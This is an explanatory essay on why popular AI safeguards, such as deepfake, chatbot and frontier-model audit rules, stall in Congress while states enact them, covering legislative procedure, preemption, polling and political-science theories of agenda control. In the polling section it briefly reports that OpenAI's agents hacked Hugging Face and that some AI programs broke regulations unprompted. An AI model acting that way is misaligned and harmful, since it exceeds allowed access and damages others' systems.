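# Why popular AI safeguards stall in Congress while spreading through state legislatures

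## What counts as an AI safeguard, and how does a bill become law?

An AI safeguard is a legal rule meant to prevent or remedy harm from artificial intelligence. Examples include a ban on fake sexual images of real people and a requirement that companies with the most powerful AI models test those models for dangerous abilities. Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they want such rules, yet by December 2026 Congress had passed very few, while state legislatures had passed hundreds of laws on AI.

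Dozens of AI bills were before Congress in September, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Center Forward's *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026), a briefing from April, reported that Congress had paid close attention to AI but produced no comprehensive framework. When Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed his own state's AI law in July, he said that many in Washington are "captive to special interests", as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. That may partly explain why Congress has not acted, but a bill can also fail without any lobbying, because the rules give so many people the power to stop it.

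### Five families of safeguards

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or voice recording of a person, made or altered with AI. Laws on sexual deepfakes typically make it a crime to post, say, a fake nude of a classmate without her consent. Congress passed one, the Take It Down Act, in 2025. Laws on election deepfakes protect voters. For example, a state might require a visible label on any AI-made video of a candidate in the weeks before an election.

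A digital replica is an AI copy of a real person's voice or likeness. Digital replica laws protect performers' livelihoods. For example, a singer could sue a company that releases a song using a replica of her voice. A fourth family of laws covers chatbots that children use. A typical rule makes the company behind a companion chatbot remind a thirteen-year-old every few hours that she is talking to a program. A growing number of Republican- and Democratic-controlled states restrict how chatbots interact with children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story.

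The remaining family applies to frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable models. Legislators usually identify these companies by computing power or revenue. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chose computing power for the FRONTIER Act, the House bill they introduced in July 2026. It covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps), including those used in later substantial modifications. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, so its duties can begin before it has a product.

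Rules for frontier developers vary in how much they demand. Under a testing rule, the company checks its own model for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons. A reporting rule requires it to tell the government or the public what it found and what has gone wrong. An audit rule requires a review by an outsider. Illinois's law requires large AI companies to write plans for reducing risk and to undergo an independent audit every year, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the company follows its own policies, not whether those policies are good enough.

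### An audit bill in Congress

Suppose a member of the House wants to extend Illinois's audit requirement to the whole country. She drafts a hypothetical Model Audit Act, which would require every frontier developer to hire an independent auditor once a year. *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes the steps her bill would have to go through.

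A House member introduces a bill by putting it in the hopper, a wooden box on the House floor, or by filing it electronically, and the bill then gets a number. Nobody can stop a member from doing this, so a count of introduced bills is a poor guide to what Congress will do. A bill can become law only during the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and after that the sponsor of an unfinished bill has to start over.

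The bill is next assigned to one or more committees, a step called referral. In the House, the Speaker refers the bill to every committee with jurisdiction over some part of it, on the advice of a nonpartisan official called the parliamentarian. Each committee may work only on its own part, and one takes the lead. The FRONTIER Act went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Senate nearly always refers a bill to a single committee, the one with jurisdiction over the bill's main subject. Referral rarely stops a bill by itself, but it determines whose cooperation the sponsor will need.

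Committee is the first stage at which one person can stop the audit bill. Committees receive far more bills than they can work on, and the chair, who always belongs to the majority party, chooses which ones get attention. A chair who dislikes the bill can block it by leaving it off the schedule, without arguing against it or organizing votes. Political scientists use the term "agenda control" for this power to decide which bills get a vote. Because the bill never gets a vote, no member has to go on record against audits, and voters who favor them have no roll call to complain about.

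A chair who supports the bill might hold a hearing, where witnesses from agencies, industry and citizens' groups speak and answer questions, but the rules don't require one. The bill does normally need a markup, the committee meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it. The chair picks the text members start from, which can be a new draft instead of the sponsor's. Members could keep the title but make the yearly audit voluntary. If a majority votes to report the bill, it moves on to the full House. Markups seldom end in defeat, because committees rarely hold one unless they expect the bill to win. A subcommittee may do much of this work first, but only the full committee can report a bill.

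A reported bill goes on a calendar, which amounts to a list of bills that the House could take up if its leaders wished. Many never come up. The leaders of the majority party decide, and they have two main routes to the floor:

- Under suspension of the rules, the House debates for at most 40 minutes, allows no amendments from the floor and needs two-thirds of those voting to pass the bill. Most bills that reach the floor go this way. With all 435 members voting, 146 can stop the audit bill.
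- Under a special rule, the Rules Committee sets the terms of debate, and the bill itself then needs only a simple majority. That committee has nine majority members and four from the minority, and usually works as an arm of the leadership. The House must first adopt the rule, so a majority can stop the bill there without voting on audits at all.

The Senate would normally send the House's bill to one of its own committees, whose chair has the same choice. The quick way to bring up a bill on the Senate floor is to ask for unanimous consent, which any one senator can block by objecting. If the majority leader hears of the objection beforehand and never asks for consent, the senator is said to have placed a hold on the bill.

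The slow way is a motion to proceed to the bill, and senators can debate that motion without limit. To end debate through cloture, 16 senators must sign a motion, and 60 must vote for it two session days later. Up to 30 more hours of consideration follow. The leader may need cloture once to take up the bill and again to end debate on the bill itself. Passing the bill takes only a simple majority, but 41 senators can prevent the final vote by refusing cloture.

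Even if the audit bill has 60 supporters, a single objector can't defeat it but can make it take up days of floor time that the leader might prefer to use for judges or the budget. That matters a good deal for a bill that many senators mildly support but few consider a priority. Sponsors sometimes try to avoid the delay by attaching a proposal to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defense bill. Senate rules make this easier because, in most circumstances, an amendment doesn't have to concern the same subject as the bill.

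Both chambers must pass the same text. Usually the second chamber accepts the first one's version. But if the House wants an audit every year and the Senate wants one every two years, the bill can't go to the president until they agree. They may send amendments back and forth or appoint a conference committee with members from both chambers. A majority of each chamber's negotiators must approve the compromise, and then each chamber votes on it without further amendment. In the Senate, the compromise may again need 60 votes to advance.

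The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If he does nothing, it becomes law, except in certain cases when Congress has adjourned. To override a veto, each chamber needs two-thirds of those voting, which at full attendance is 290 representatives and 67 senators. Overrides are rare, and Congress typically has to accommodate the president's position well before it sends him a bill.

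### The same bill in a state

*How a bill becomes a law*, the Washington State Legislature's public guide, shows that much of the path is similar to the one in Congress. Chamber leaders choose a committee, usually by subject, and the committee can pass the audit bill, rewrite it, reject it or take no action. If the bill affects the state budget, it must also go to a fiscal committee. A rules committee then selects the bills that the whole chamber will vote on, and it too can take no action. California has similar filters. Only a fraction of the bills that its legislators introduce reach the floor, according to the California State Capitol Museum. State lawmakers have agenda control just as Congress does, and a state committee can let the audit bill die about as quietly as a House chair can.

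State and federal procedures diverge once a bill reaches the floor. In Washington State, members debate and amend the bill at a second reading and take the final vote at a third, and the usual sequence includes no 60-percent vote to end debate. A few states, most famously Nebraska, do require a supermajority to end debate. In Illinois, a bill needs only a bare majority, but of all elected members, which is 30 votes in the Senate and 60 in the House, according to the unofficial citizens' guide *How a Bill Becomes Law*. An absence therefore has the same effect as a no vote. Once the bill has passed one chamber, the other repeats the process, and a conference committee can settle any differences.

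Governors can often act on a bill more selectively than the president can. Washington's governor can veto certain sections and sign the rest, so the Model Audit Act might become law with its audit requirement but without its fines. Arkansas's governor can send a bill back with amendments. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses in Washington, but only a simple majority of both chambers in Arkansas, according to the Arkansas House of Representatives' *How a Bill Becomes a Law*. The same majority that passed a bill in Arkansas can therefore override the governor's veto.

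The Illinois audit law became law quickly. The legislature passed it in May 2026 with nearly unanimous support, ABC News reported, and Pritzker signed it on July 6. Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, and LegiScan lists it as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee.

### When federal and state rules meet

If Congress passes a law on AI, it can displace state laws already in force under the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution. Lawyers call this preemption, and how far it reaches depends largely on how Congress drafts the statute. Suppose Illinois requires yearly audits, and Congress then passes a weaker law that requires frontier developers only to file safety reports. Here is what a developer would have to do in Illinois under three designs of that federal law.

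| Federal design | The developer's duties in Illinois | How long this lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Federal floor | Federal reports and state audits | As long as both laws stand |
| Full preemption (a "ceiling") | Federal reports only | Until Congress changes its law |
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI rules | Federal reports only | Ten years, after which Illinois can enforce its audits again |

A federal floor is a minimum standard that leaves states free to be stricter. Researchers at Duke University (2022) explain that drafters usually build one by combining an express preemption clause with a savings clause, which preserves state laws that impose tougher requirements. The federal Clean Water Act, for example, overrides state pollution standards weaker than the federal one but lets states adopt stronger ones, and ChangeLab Solutions notes that states have done so. A federal ceiling bars states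 from going further. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the large technology companies, drew this contrast in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, complaining that an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

A moratorium is a fixed period during which states may not pass or enforce certain laws. Congress can impose one without setting a federal standard to replace those laws. House Republicans tried this in 2025 in their budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. For ten years, their provision would have barred states and cities from enforcing any law that specifically targets AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. Under that version, a developer in Illinois would not have had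 to provide audits or reports. The Senate removed the provision before the package passed. A moratorium can be hard to distinguish from preemption, since Congress may put an end date on either. The Obernolte-Trahan draft of June 2026 would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

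Even if the federal law has no clause overriding state rules, the Illinois audits might not survive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019), courts can find that Congress implicitly displaced state law when federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves states no room, when a company can't obey both laws, or when the state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted to achieve. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a state-law claim that a car should have had a driver's airbag, even though the federal statute contained a clause preserving ordinary liability suits. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices, and the majority thought the claim would frustrate that plan. A developer could similarly argue that Congress chose reports to spare companies from audits, and the outcome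 would be uncertain until a court ruled.

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act narrowed its preemption clause to the catastrophic risks the bill covers, leaving child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing to the states, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, their summary names the state laws that the July version would override: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, the audit law that Pritzker signed that same month. Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19, and the full text was still to come, Targeted News Service reported.

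## How popular are AI safeguards, and does popularity move policy?

Polls from 2025 and 2026 agree that most Americans want limits on AI. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that 91 percent of Americans want safety guardrails, a figure from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, and asked how important it is that the United States establish guardrails for AI systems. The 91 percent combines the 74 percent who said "very important" with the 17 percent who said "somewhat important," so it includes people whose support is weaker.

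Quinnipiac also found that 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, while 9 percent opposed it. Twenty-four percent had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 74 percent had little or none.

Alarming news may have raised these numbers, but it seems to have hardly changed the share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and the head of Anthropic had since promised to slow its most advanced work, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). In February, 63 percent of adults said AI was moving too fast and 2 percent said too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In late September,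 the Associated Press and the research organization NORC asked 2,140 adults a similar question, and 64 percent said too fast, according to Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

Polls on deepfakes are harder to interpret. In a June 2026 survey of 1,033 registered voters by Narrative Strategies, 59 percent chose misinformation, scams or fake content as a concern about AI, more than chose any other item on the list. The question measured worry rather than support for a law, and the category is broad enough to include both fraudulent phone calls and sexual deepfakes.

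### Republicans and Democrats

Several pollsters published results by party. YouGov (2026) polled adults from May 29 to June 1 about the pace of AI. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, required respondents to choose between safety and innovation. Demand Progress, an advocacy group that campaigns against the tech industry's influence, published *National AI Toplines* (2025), a November 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters.

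| Share who... | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| say AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 59% | 66% | YouGov |
| put safety ahead of innovation | 80% | 77% | 73% | *Trump and AI* |
| distrust AI companies to prioritize safety | 78% | 75% | 58% | Demand Progress |
| worry about misinformation, scams or fake content | 61% | 54% | 58% | Narrative Strategies |
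| worry about humans losing control of powerful AI | 44% | 40% | 50% | Narrative Strategies |

The parties differ most on trust in AI companies, and even there most Republicans agree with most Democrats. Republicans are slightly more worried than Democrats about losing control of AI. The AP-NORC poll showed a wider split over pace, with about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans saying AI was developing too fast. President Trump had by then come out against slowing down, and some Republicans may have followed him. But two pollsters using different questions and samples can easily differ by that much, so the wider split is weak evidence of a partisan turn.

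### Agreement on guardrails, but which ones?

The word "guardrails" can describe very different policies. Two days after Quinnipiac finished its interviews, Trump announced that AI executives had agreed to voluntary measures, including outside assessments of their models. Someone who thinks that deal is enough and someone who wants the Model Audit Act, with fines for any company that skips its audit, can both be part of the 91 percent. The question about independent standards is stricter because it mentions a requirement, but it doesn't specify who would write the standards, what would happen to a company that failed them, or whether Illinois could require more than the federal government does.

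Support tends to shrink once a question names the institution that would regulate AI. In an August 2023 YouGov poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation, 82 percent of voters did not trust tech executives to regulate AI. But 56 percent supported a federal agency to do it, 14 percent opposed one, and almost a third took neither side, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, described a similar pattern among registered voters two years later. Eight in 10 wanted a careful approach to AI, but there was little agreement on who should regulate it.

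Many Americans also doubt that the government would regulate AI well. In a Pew survey, 67 percent had little or no confidence in the U.S. government to do so, and 59 percent had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*. Democrats were more skeptical of the government than Republicans were. A Democrat might well want strict rules but not want a Republican administration to be the only one writing them.

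In a late 2025 YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, opponents of adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill outnumbered supporters by roughly three to one. But few voters have thought much about preemption, and many will rely on the pollster's description of it. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which opposes preemption, told respondents in January that Trump had signed an order that "restricts states from enacting their own laws" on AI. A supporter could have described the order just as accurately as an attempt to replace many sets of rules with one national standard. Some people would probably have answered the two versions differently, so a lopsided result on preemption deserves less weight than one on safety standards.

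Other questionnaires give respondents information that ordinary voters don't have. In August 2025 the Program for Public Consultation (2025), a research group at the University of Maryland, first told people that some AI programs had broken regulations without being told to, given wrong information and treated some groups unfairly. Such a survey can show what people might think after reading a briefing, but it is a poor guide to what they would say to a candidate at their door.

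Support for caution holds up when voters hear the main argument for speed, that the United States has to stay ahead of countries like China. Only 2 in 10 chose rapid development when Fox News presented them with that argument. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81 percent put safety before innovation, but 69 percent also thought it important to stay ahead of China, and Claims Journal observed that the poll leaves unclear how people rank the two. AP-NORC's results suggest that safety ranks higher. About 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said that about competing with China.

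A poll's sponsor can shape its message without falsifying anything. Two groups with opposite interests surveyed American voters about AI during the same week in November 2025. TechNet (2025), a trade association for technology companies, highlighted that 55 percent were optimistic that AI tools would improve their lives. Demand Progress asked about the companies and found that 70 percent distrusted them to put safety first. Both results are believable because a person can find a chatbot useful and distrust the company that makes it. Quinnipiac, which has no stake in the outcome, found that 74 percent distrusted AI leaders, so Demand Progress's figure does not look inflated.

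### How many people vote on it?

Salience is how much voters care about an issue, regardless of which side they take. Suppose a voter wants yearly audits of AI companies but votes based on grocery prices. Her representative can ignore the Model Audit Act without losing her vote, and a poll that counts her as a supporter doesn't show this.

In an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults conducted October 8 to 12, 2026, about 8 in 10 registered voters said lowering the cost of living should be one of the next Congress's highest priorities, and about 7 in 10 said the same of ending the war with Iran. About 4 in 10 said so of new laws regulating AI (Sanders and Catalini, 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*), about the same as the share who wanted Congress to investigate the Trump administration. In the same survey, 85 percent counted the economy among the issues most important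 to their vote, 69 percent health care and 35 percent AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*).

Thirty-five percent is a sizable minority for a subject that barely figured in national politics a few years earlier. But respondents could call many issues important at once, and the number who put AI first must be much smaller. In the AP Voter Poll on Election Day, about 4 in 10 voters chose the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). That leaves around 3 in 10 voters for all other issues combined, including immigration, health care, the war and AI. The survey reached about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), so sampling error can't explain much of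 the gap between AI and the top two issues.

AI looks much more important to voters when a survey question doesn't list competing issues. In *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, Harbath reported that 81 percent of voters considered it at least important for anyone running for president in 2028 to have a clear plan for regulating AI and protecting jobs. Respondents didn't have to choose between AI and other priorities, and the question combined AI rules with jobs, which voters care about anyway. The AP-NORC surveys measure salience better because they ask about AI alongside other issues.

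After the midterms, which gave Democrats both chambers of Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont told CNN that AI had become a major campaign issue all over the country. The evidence is strongest on data centers, the large buildings that house the computers running AI models. Quinnipiac found that 72 percent of adults would oppose one in their community, up from 65 percent in March. In October, 30 percent of registered voters told Gallup that data-center construction was extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47 percent for the situation in Iran. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), big majorities of November voters opposed data centers in their community, and its exit polls in Ohio's Senate race found that voters who opposed them backed the Democratic winner, Sherrod Brown.

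A voter angry about a data center may be thinking mostly of her monthly electricity bill. Rules for testing frontier AI models have no comparable effect on her household, so a member of Congress could satisfy her by opposing the data center without ever taking a position on AI audits.

Neither party has much to gain by making AI its own issue. About 4 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of people who identify with a party thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. A party might see an opening in that, but it could also reasonably doubt that voters would reward it for passing a law.

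### When majorities get what they want

Political scientists have measured how often policy follows opinion, and their results suggest that it is fairly ordinary for popular AI safeguards to stall in Congress. The best-known study is Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about proposed changes in national policy. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among the affluent (those at the 90th percentile of income). They also recorded which major interest groups supported or opposed it, and whether the government adopted it within four years.

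Changes that about 80 percent of the public favored happened about 43 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for changes favored by narrow majorities. A proposal as popular as independent safety standards for AI would thus have had somewhat worse than even odds, before accounting for opposition. Because the window is four years, a proposal that pollsters tested in August 2023, like the federal AI agency, would have until August 2027 to count as a success.

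Gilens and Page's more controversial result comes from regression, a statistical method that estimates the separate effect of several influences. On their own, the preferences of middle-income Americans predicted policy quite well, with a coefficient of 0.64. When the model also included the affluent and interest groups, that coefficient fell to 0.03, or nearly zero, while the coefficients for the affluent and interest groups were 0.76 and 0.56. On this reading, average citizens get the policies they want mainly when richer people or organized interests want them too.

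Omar Bashir's *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) argued that the test was prone to understate the influence of middle-income Americans by a wide margin. Middle-income and affluent Americans want the same things on most issues, which makes it hard to separate their influence with regression. The full model also explained only about 7 percent of the variation in policy outcomes.

Peter Enns made a different objection in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015). Affluent and middle-income people may differ in how much they support a policy, but they tend to rank policies alike. So even if government followed only the affluent, people in the middle would still get much of what they wanted. Gilens replied that this would be representation by coincidence, and that it would fail people in the middle when their interests diverged from those of the rich.

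J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalyzed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that majorities of rich and middle-income people took opposite sides on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. The rich got their preferred outcome in 53 percent of those cases and middle-income people in 47 percent.

The critics make the stronger case about the 0.03 figure, which looks too fragile to support the claim that average citizens have no influence. But their objections don't remove the other pattern, that large majorities who want new policies often fail to get them, regardless of who else supports them. Supporters of AI safeguards face this problem in Congress because they want new laws, and their opponents succeed if Congress does nothing.

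Bryan Jones, Heather Larsen-Price and John Wilkerson, in *Representation and American Governing Institutions* (2009), compared the problems Americans called the most important facing the country with the subjects government worked on, from hearings to finished laws. Public priorities matched government activity best where acting was easy, and the match weakened as the rules made action harder. On that pattern, a concern like AI, which ranks well below the cost of living, should produce hearings and bills sooner than laws. Congress's record of many AI bills and few AI laws fits.

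### Majorities in the states

One possible explanation for why state legislatures pass AI laws that stall in Congress is that they listen to voters more closely. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips tested whether state policy in general follows public opinion. Few polls interview enough people in Wyoming or Vermont to measure opinion there, so they estimated it from national surveys. They calculated how people of each age, race, sex and level of education tended to answer in each state, then weighted the answers by each group's share of the state's population. This gave them estimates of support in every state for 39 policies, on subjects including abortion, health care, education and law enforcement.

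States were more likely to have a policy the more popular it was with their residents, but policy matched what the majority wanted only about half the time. Both findings can be true. If 60 percent of voters in one state and 75 percent in another want a measure, the second state may be more likely to adopt it, but it's possible that neither will.

Policy matched public opinion better on salient issues, in states with legislative term limits, and in states with professional legislatures, which have longer sessions, better pay and more staff. Low salience should, if anything, count against AI safeguards in the states as it does in Congress, since voters who rank AI below the cost of living have the same priorities in state elections.

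Advocates sometimes infer public opinion from enacted laws, but those laws are weak evidence of what the majority wants if state policy departs from majority opinion about half the time. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, argued that the laws states have passed express a growing consensus on how Americans want AI governed. The polls do point to broad agreement on principles.

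By Hayden's own count, states enacted 136 of the 1,136 AI bills introduced in 2025, or 12 percent. Of the 276 AI-related laws he counts from 2023 through 2025, only 33 put specific duties on the companies that develop or use AI, and those 33 came from 12 states. National polls don't measure opinion in each state, but 73 percent of Republicans and 80 percent of Democrats put safety ahead of innovation, so few states are likely to have a majority on the other side. Voters in most of the 38 states without such laws probably wanted much the same as voters in the other 12, so something other than popularity must largely explain why only some states passed them.

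## Why do bills with majority support never get a vote?

Many popular bills stall in Congress, including some unrelated to technology. The Major Richard Star Act would let more veterans with combat injuries collect both their full military retirement pay and their full disability benefits. Veterans' groups made it a top priority and it had ample support in both parties, but it stalled for years over how to offset its cost of about $11 billion, according to Roll Call's *Veterans benefit bill gets 218 signatures on discharge petition* (2026). In September 2026 its supporters went around House leaders with a discharge petition, which lets 218 members force a vote.

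Political scientists disagree about why bills with majority support never get a vote. Some study how a subject gets lawmakers' attention, and others study who can stop a bill that already has it. More than one theory can be right, but their predictions differ about which AI bills will pass and when.

### How a subject gets attention

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on 247 interviews with congressional staff, officials, lobbyists and researchers who worked on health and transportation policy in the late 1970s. Kingdon wanted to know why some subjects got serious attention while others, no less important, got none.

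According to Kingdon, three things have to come together. Officials must see a condition as a problem that needs action, often because of a disaster or a worsening statistic. Specialists must have a workable proposal, which they may have been refining for years. And the politics must be favorable, which depends on the national mood, the last election and who holds the important jobs. The three usually develop separately. A crisis or a new president opens a "policy window", when someone with a proposal ready can join them. The window may close within months.

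On this theory, alarming news about AI isn't enough to produce a law. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Trahan and Obernolte were only just introducing the FRONTIER Act, and they were still revising it in November. Sexual deepfakes are an easier case because a lawmaker can describe both the harm and the remedy in a sentence.

Kingdon's theory explains past laws better than it predicts new ones. Whenever a bill fails, someone can claim that the proposal wasn't ready or the politics were wrong. A fair test requires specifying beforehand what counts as a ready proposal and a favorable moment.

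Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones put more weight on the limits of attention in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). Congress can debate only a few subjects at once, so it leaves the rest to specialists in committees, agencies and interest groups. These people tend to agree with one another and make small changes. Policy can stay much the same for decades, then change quickly once outsiders take an interest, describe the subject in a new way and bring it to a court or committee that the specialists don't control.

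Nuclear power was one of their main examples. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission, the industry and a single joint committee of Congress all promoted it as cheap, modern energy. Opponents later recast it as dangerous and took their case to courts, state regulators and other committees. By the end of the 1970s, American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors.

Jones and Baumgartner found a similar pattern in federal budgets in *The Politics of Attention* (2005). Spending on most programs barely changed from year to year, but occasionally it jumped or collapsed, and moderate changes were rarer than a bell curve would predict. If AI legislation follows this pattern, a long period with few federal AI laws is weak evidence of how many Congress will pass the next year.

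### A bill with 300 supporters

A lack of attention can't explain why the Star Act stalled, because members knew about it and supported it for years. Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins, in *Setting the Agenda* (2005), argue that the majority party in the House behaves like a cartel, a group of firms that agree to restrict what reaches the market. Its members let committee chairs, the Speaker and the Rules Committee control the agenda, and those leaders keep bills the party dislikes off the floor. Cox and McCubbins date this arrangement to 1890, when Speaker Thomas Reed took away the minority's main means of delay.

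Members accept the arrangement because they share a party label. A bill that splits the party can damage the label and force some members to take an embarrassing vote. The arrangement may block a bill a member likes, but it also protects her from bills that would hurt her.

Here is an invented example. Suppose the Model Audit Act has 300 supporters in a House where the majority party holds 220 seats.

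| | For audits | Against audits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority party | 90 | 130 | 220 |
| Minority party | 210 | 5 | 215 |
| Whole House | 300 | 135 | 435 |

If the Speaker scheduled the bill, it would pass 300 to 135, a margin large enough for suspension of the rules and even a veto override. But 59 percent of the Speaker's own party would be on the losing side of a vote their leader had arranged.

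The Speaker also needs those 130 members to keep the job. If all 435 members vote for a Speaker and the minority backs its own candidate, three defectors from the majority leave its candidate short of the 218 votes needed. Kevin McCarthy lost the speakership in October 2023, when eight Republicans joined the Democrats to remove him three days after he relied on Democratic votes to pass a stopgap spending bill. Angering 130 members would hurt the Speaker more than pleasing 90 would help, so the audit bill stays off the schedule.

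### Forcing a vote

A discharge petition takes that choice away from the Speaker. The Congressional Research Service's *Discharge Procedure in the House* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The bill must sit in committee for 30 legislative days, which are roughly the days on which the House meets.
2. Any member can then file a petition, and 218 members must sign it. The House clerk publishes their names.
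3. Seven more legislative days must pass. Any signer can then announce that she will offer the motion, and the Speaker must schedule it within two legislative days.
4. The House debates the motion for 20 minutes and votes. If a majority agrees, supporters can move to take up the bill.

Supporters now usually file the petition on a special rule they have written, which lets them set the terms of debate and limit amendments. This also prevents the committee from blocking the petition by suddenly reporting the bill.

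If all 210 minority-party supporters of the audit bill sign its petition, only eight of its 90 majority-party supporters need to join them. But those eight would be publicly rebuking their own leaders, which can hurt them. Virginia Foxx, the Republican who chairs the Rules Committee, wanted contributions back from Republicans in competitive races, several of whom had signed petitions, according to Exiled Policy's *The Discharge Petition Process Is a Way to Break the Legislative Logjam*.

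Many members will therefore vote for a bill but not sign a petition to bring it to the floor. In 2026 seven Republicans signed a petition on a bill to speed up union contract negotiations (Axios, *Mike Johnson gets bypassed more than any past speaker*, 2026), but 28 voted for the final package once it reached the floor (Washington Examiner, *How the 'discharge petition' is frustrating House leadership*). In November all 214 Democrats and four Republicans signed a petition for a second bill on the files of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein (ABC News, *Discharge petition on 2nd Epstein files bill secures 218 signatures*, 2026). All four Republicans were about to leave Congress, which gave leaders little hold over them.

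The discharge petition process is also slow. The House met on 113 days in the first eight months of 2026. At that pace, the 39 legislative days of waiting would take almost three months, not counting the time needed to gather signatures. Members also can't offer the motion in the last six days of a session. The FRONTIER Act had practically no chance of getting through this way in 2026, because its sponsors introduced it in late July and the House left in mid-September until after the midterms.

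If the audit bill passes the House, the Senate majority leader still has to be willing to bring it up, because the Senate has no comparable petition. Then 60 senators have to vote for cloture. If the majority party holds 53 seats and senators divide in the same proportions as House members, about 22 of the 53 and 46 of the other 47 support audits. That makes 68 votes, enough to end debate and just enough to override a veto. If only 12 majority-party senators support the bill, it fails even with all 47 minority votes, because 59 is one short of cloture.

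Some bills with majority support have fallen well short of the 60 votes they needed in the Senate. By December 2025, a petition had secured a House vote on a three-year extension of health insurance subsidies, and the bill looked set to pass there. But it had just received only 51 votes in the Senate, according to Wake Up To Politics' *Has Mike Johnson Lost Control of the House?*

### The 60th senator

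Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) argues that a bill's fate depends on the members whose votes are needed to end a filibuster or override a veto. These members are often far from the political center, so gridlock is normal even when one party controls the House, the Senate and the White House. Bills that do pass usually have support from both parties.

On a hypothetical scale of AI regulation, 0 means no federal duties for AI companies and 10 means a government license for every powerful model. Current federal law is at 0, a law requiring safety reports is at 4, and a law requiring yearly audits is at 6. If each senator votes for whichever option is closer to her own position, anyone above 2 prefers reports to nothing, and anyone above 3 prefers audits to nothing. If the 60th strictest senator is at 2.5, the Senate can pass the reporting law, but it can't pass audits even if 55 senators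 want them, because ending a filibuster takes 60 votes.

Presidents can also block bills that most of Congress supports. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare cite family leave, which Congress favored but the president would veto. President George H. W. Bush vetoed family leave bills in 1990 and 1992, and President Bill Clinton signed one in 1993. Vetoes can be rare because Congress usually adjusts to the president's position beforehand. The Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026) lists none from January through August 2026. One petition forced a House vote on a bill to undo Trump's limits on federal unions, but The Spokesman-Review noted that Trump would probably veto the bill even if the Senate passed it.

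If federal law really requires almost nothing of AI companies, Krehbiel's theory predicts that Congress would have passed at least a weak law by now, because nearly everyone prefers to move an extreme policy at least a little. The theory could still be right if many senators truly prefer no rules, or if they count state laws as part of current policy. A senator from Illinois, which already requires audits, might see a national law that requires only reports and overrides the state's audits as a step backward.

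### Do party leaders really block bills?

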